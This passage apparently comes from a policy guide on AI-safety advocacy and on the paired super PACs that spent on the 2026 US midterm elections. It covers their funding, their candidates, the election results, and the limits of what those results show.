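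The organisation should send this only if it is true, and should be willing to send Republicans the same words. New requests to these chairs can start with the people who would be harmed and the company that would be responsible. Some Democrats worry about falling behind China, so the writer should be ready to say how many weeks a test would take and what the government could ask of China in return.

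### Signs that the frame has taken over

The easiest sign to spot is a change in what an organisation asks for. If it set out to get independent testing and its latest draft contains only chip controls, procurement bans and money for American models, it is now working on competition with China, whatever its stated mission. Comparing the first and latest versions of its main proposal takes a few minutes.

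People who still want safety for its own sake can say how much of the US lead over China they would give up to get it. Before the next negotiation, each staffer could write down the longest delay they would accept for a mandatory test. If the answer is "none", they have adopted the opponent's position. A staffer who has never thought about it will probably give way the first time a member asks whether testing would slow America down.

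It is also a bad sign if an advocate repeats an inflated claim about a Chinese model because it gets them meetings, or feels relieved when talks between Washington and Beijing fail, because an agreement would weaken their argument. The same is true if they demand tests for DeepSeek's models but waive them for an American model with the same abilities, since a system that escapes its developer's control is no safer if the developer is American.

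## Backing candidates in both parties

Advocates can also try to influence who gets elected. In 2026, AI executives, investors, researchers and safety groups spent tens of millions of dollars on congressional elections. Most of the money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. The two largest networks each set up one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans.

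### Why the super PACs came in pairs

The crypto industry provided the model. As Sledge (2026) describes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, its super PAC, Fairshake, built a very large fund before the 2024 election, then used it to punish candidates who wanted stricter rules and to help allies in both parties. Such a fund can influence members of Congress without spending anything in their races, because a senator may be swayed just by the fear that one vote could bring $10 million of hostile advertising. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, attributes much of crypto's leverage in Congress to this fear.

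Separate committees make it easier to work in both parties. A conservative donor may not want to pay for a committee that also elects Democrats, and a Republican in a primary would struggle to explain support from such a committee. Safety groups also wanted to stop AI regulation from becoming a Democratic cause. Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who runs ARI, founded Public First Action with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. In Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), Stewart said that protecting children and keeping advanced technology from China "are not partisan issues". Carson promised that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards".

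### Three ways to spend the money

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single federal law in place of state ones. Fortune (2025) reported that it started in August 2025 with about $100 million and a plan to support friendly candidates in both parties. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. By April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). It gave $10 million each to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans, according to a filing described in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Curi's *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026) reported that Brockman later withdrew a planned second gift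 of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI.

Public First also spends in both parties, but on candidates who favour stronger safeguards. Its super PACs are Jobs and Democracy, for Democrats, and Defending Our Values, for Republicans. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind them, on the condition that it does not spend the money on elections. The condition has a limited effect, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for other work and save other donors' money for campaigns. Dario Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. Public First Action does not have to name its donors, and Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised safety groups for asking AI companies to be open while hiding some of their own funding.

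The two networks are closer on preemption than one might expect from rivals. Public First has fought attempts to override state laws, but Carson said in an article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office that if Congress adopted comprehensive federal rules, "preemption is a natural part of our constitutional order".

Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance mostly try to defeat candidates. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, leads Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy. In October the group bought $2.5 million of advertisements against two Republican senators, Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas, according to *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026). Guardrails, whose stated goal is to "make AI money politically toxic", gets money from AI workers, a teachers' union and a professors' association. It had raised $11.7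 million by mid-October for its super PAC and a related nonprofit. Most of its targets are Republicans, but it sometimes opposes Democrats.

### How much they spent

AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million by 6 November, according to figures Gage took from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Industry groups spent $27.9 million of that, and groups that favour stronger rules spent $44.4 million.

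Later filings change the industry figure. PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* (2026), which covers spending reported by 11 November, lists $36.0 million from Leading the Future's network, with about $27.9 million supporting candidates and $8.2 million opposing one. The $27.9 million matches Transformer's earlier industry total, which therefore probably left out the $8.2 million. Adding it back gives about $80 million in all, close to the $79 million in White's tracker. Groups that favour regulation still spent more than the industry did. Post-election reports, due by 3 December, may change these totals again.

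These totals also leave out some of the industry's money. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to the Intercept analysis summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

The two paired networks spent $50.7 million in primaries, 42% of it on one candidate. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's frontier safety law, the RAISE Act, was running for an open House seat in Manhattan. Public First spent about $15 million to support him, and Leading the Future spent about $8 million to oppose him. An early industry advertisement warned that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules" (WYSU, 2026). Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result did not clearly give Leading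 the Future an ally.

Excluding Bores's Manhattan primary, Public First's network spent about twice as much on Republican races as on Democratic ones. Its Republican super PAC spent $7.9 million. Its Democratic super PAC spent $18.9 million, but only about $3.9 million of that went to races other than Bores's.

### The results

The table covers the main candidates these groups supported or opposed. All the results are from November except Bores's.

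| Group | What it did | Candidates who won | Candidates who lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Supported Democrats | Jared Moskowitz (Florida), others in safe seats | – |
| Leading the Future | Supported Republicans | Several in safe seats | Darline Graham (South Carolina, Senate), Aaron Flint (Montana), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina) |
| Public First | Supported Democrats | Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania), Scott Wiener (California) | Alex Bores (New York, June primary) |
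| Public First | Supported Republicans | Pete Ricketts (Nebraska, Senate) | Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama), Scott Singer (Florida) |
| Tomorrow Together | Opposed Republicans | – | Jon Husted (Ohio, Senate), Roger Marshall (Kansas, Senate), Juan Ciscomani (Arizona), Tom Barrett (Michigan), Derrick Van Orden (Wisconsin), Rob Bresnahan (Pennsylvania) |
| Guardrails Alliance | Opposed Republicans and one Democrat | – | Jon Husted, Aaron Flint, Laurie Buckhout, Jay Feely (Arizona), Jimmy Gomez (Democrat, California) |

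Leading the Future's biggest general-election loss was in South Carolina, where its super PACs spent $4.8 million on Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" (Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The two groups that attacked candidates had a perfect record, usually given as 11 out of 11. That figure counts Husted twice, so they defeated ten people, nine of them Republicans.

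### Why this does not show what the money did

Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans in November, so a group that opposed Republicans was likely to look successful whatever its advertisements achieved. As a baseline, PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) reports that the main Democratic super PAC for House races put 91% of its general-election money behind winners, compared with 4% for its Republican counterpart. In Senate races the figures were 100% and 3%, but gaps this large are poor evidence of how much better one party's advertisements were.

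If each of the nine targeted Republicans had a 91% chance of losing before either group spent anything, all nine would lose about 43% of the time (0.91⁹). This calculation is rough because the 91% is a share of money, not of races. It also treats the races as independent, but a national swing tends to make candidates lose together, which makes all nine losses more likely.

The same baseline makes Public First's Republican losses less damning. One win among five Republicans is a poor record, but the party's main House and Senate groups did no better with far more money. Public First can claim little credit for the Nebraska win, because crypto super PACs spent almost $13.5 million against Ricketts's independent opponent. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Husted even though crypto groups spent $64 million to keep Brown out of the Senate, more than 25 times what Tomorrow Together spent on advertisements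 in Ohio and Kansas combined.

Some groups also choose races they are very likely to win. Fairshake told an industry newsletter that it had backed winners in about 92% of its races. White found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future did something similar through American Mission, which spent $747,550 on Chris Gober and $511,025 on Jessica Steinmann in Texas primaries that both won without a run-off, according to Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us*. By PaidForPolitics' count, 69% of the network's general-election money in decided races backed winners, compared with 44% for all outside spending. Safe seats explain much of that success, since the network lost all three competitive races that Gage lists.

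Public First had spent only $1.1 million in the general-election races that PaidForPolitics could score, because most of its money had gone into primaries. For instance, safety groups spent $263,250 on Bob Brooks before his May primary. That money could have helped him win the nomination, but his November victory mostly reflects what happened in the six months after the primary.

Even if super PAC spending clearly affected votes, that would not show what voters think about AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that super PACs on both sides used generic names and ran advertisements that never mentioned AI. A voter who chose Gober because of an advertisement may not have known that the AI industry had paid for it.

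### What would be informative

A better comparison would match targeted Republicans with untargeted ones in similar seats and measure how far each group fell below expectations. Suppose the targeted Republicans did 8 points worse than their party had in the previous election, and the untargeted ones did 7 points worse. The best estimate of the effect of targeting would then be one point, even if every targeted candidate lost.

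Nine races are too few to detect an effect that small. If results in similar districts typically vary by about 4 points for unrelated reasons, the average of nine races has a margin of error of about 2.7 points. The untargeted candidates are also an imperfect comparison. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) cites a Semafor report that Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, so many Republicans whom no AI group targeted faced much the same message.

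The groups could get better evidence from an experiment. In the 2028 primaries, a super PAC could pair similar precincts within a district, randomly choose one of each pair to receive its leaflets, and compare the votes. This would cost little, because the super PAC would only have to withhold leaflets from some precincts. The method would work less well for television ads, which are harder to confine to particular precincts.

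Donors also want more than votes. Public First hopes that members it helps will support safety rules, and Leading the Future hopes that other candidates will see what happened to Bores and keep quiet. If the FRONTIER Act returns in 2027, researchers could look for both effects by comparing how often members who received help sign on with how often members who had similar records on AI but received none do. Matching members by their earlier records is essential because groups tend to help people who already agree with them.

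### Republican allies or a Democratic cause

Some groups want to keep funding Republican allies, while others think one party now supports regulation and that they should take full advantage of its support.

The case for Republican allies rests on the 60 votes a bill needs in the Senate. *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026) reports that Democrats gained at least seven seats there. That would give them 54 or a few more if they held all their own, so a bill would still need around six Republicans. Leading the Future makes the same argument, and told Curi that anyone serious about safety should be "building a broad coalition for action". The group has an obvious interest in discouraging attacks on its own candidates, but it is right that a bill would need votes from both parties.

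Republicans who support safety rules also need help more than Democrats do, because they risk both an industry-funded primary challenge and the president's anger. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor, told Curi that he donates to members of both parties who seem willing to take AI risks seriously. He wanted to reassure politicians who might otherwise stay silent for fear of a rich opponent.

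Supporters of a Democratic strategy answer that this protection has won few Republican votes so far. Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails, said that Republican leaders and the administration are "on the other side of the majority of Americans on AI", and that Democrats should boldly take up the issue. Her argument has become stronger since November because Democrats will set the agenda in Congress. Voters are also more likely to remember a message that one party repeats everywhere. Funding Republicans in close races can replace a likely vote for regulation with a doubtful one, since a new Republican member will be under pressure to follow the president.

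A candidate's party is not always a reliable guide to AI policy. In the Florida race between Moskowitz and Singer, the industry, including Leading the Future, supported Moskowitz, the Democrat, and the safety network supported Singer, the Republican.

Guardrails has also drawn criticism from its own party. The campaign arm of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus defended Gomez's record on AI and objected to the attack on him, and some Democrats warned that the group's strategy could help elect Republicans less willing to regulate.

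Husted's defeat shows a drawback of concentrating on punishing candidates. He had supported data centres as Ohio's lieutenant governor, but in the Senate he sponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act. Sceptical groups still spent more against him than against anyone else, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). They may have had good reasons, since his seat could decide control of the Senate and his overall record was mixed. But other Republicans could conclude that moving towards regulation would not protect them from similar spending.

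Backing Republicans makes more sense if the goal is a law before 2029, but the midterms suggest choosing different ones. Most of the Republicans Public First backed ran in seats the party could lose in a bad year. A Republican who wins a contested primary in a safe seat is likely to still be in Congress when a bill needs votes, even after a Democratic wave. The other groups could keep up their attacks without discouraging members from changing their position if they announced in advance which bill a member would have to support to be left alone. Helping Democrats makes more sense for donors who expect no law until a Democrat is president, though the next Republican government could more easily repeal a law passed that way.

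Some Republicans want their party to compete on AI safety. Two days after the election, Spicer (2026) argued in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* that the party could win on the issue by 2028 if it wrote Trump's accord with AI companies into law. Sean Spicer was Trump's first press secretary, so the criticism came from inside the party. If other Republicans agree with him, safety groups will have more Republican candidates to back.

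The groups have said more about their determination than about their plans. Leading the Future describes a "multi-cycle effort" and says "2028 will show who actually cares". It has just over $20 million left, but its future funding is less certain because Brockman withdrew his gift and Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was not working. Carson said "We showed our might" and promised that Public First would keep supporting officials who back safeguards. Guardrails intends to keep making the industry's money a liability. More than 50 organisations have joined a similar campaign, QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, which asks politicians to refuse money from Leading the Future.

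### What this means for staff and donors

Later employers will probably find out if someone has worked for these groups or given to them. Transformer's database groups donors by the AI company they list as their employer and checks for new filings every six hours, according to *About This Tracker*. Curi's article in a national news outlet named two AI researchers as donors.

A job at Jobs and Democracy or Tomorrow Together will mark someone as a Democrat about as clearly as a job in a Democratic office. Democrats will see a former employee of Defending Our Values as a Republican, but Republicans close to Trump may care more about the network's ties to Anthropic. Republicans will see a former Think Big employee as a Democrat, but progressive offices that have sworn off Leading the Future's money may not want its former staff either.

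This can also affect people who never work on a campaign. Carson leads both ARI and Public First Action, so an ARI analyst who visits a member of Congress may have to answer for money that Public First spent against that member or for a rival. Analysts who want to advise both parties should ask about such links before taking a job and be able to say truthfully whether they had any part in choosing candidates.

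Giving to a nonprofit such as Public First Action usually keeps a donor's name out of federal filings, but the gift may still become public. For people who have committed to a party and plan to stay in it, a publicly disclosed donation to that party's super PAC adds little to what employers already know.
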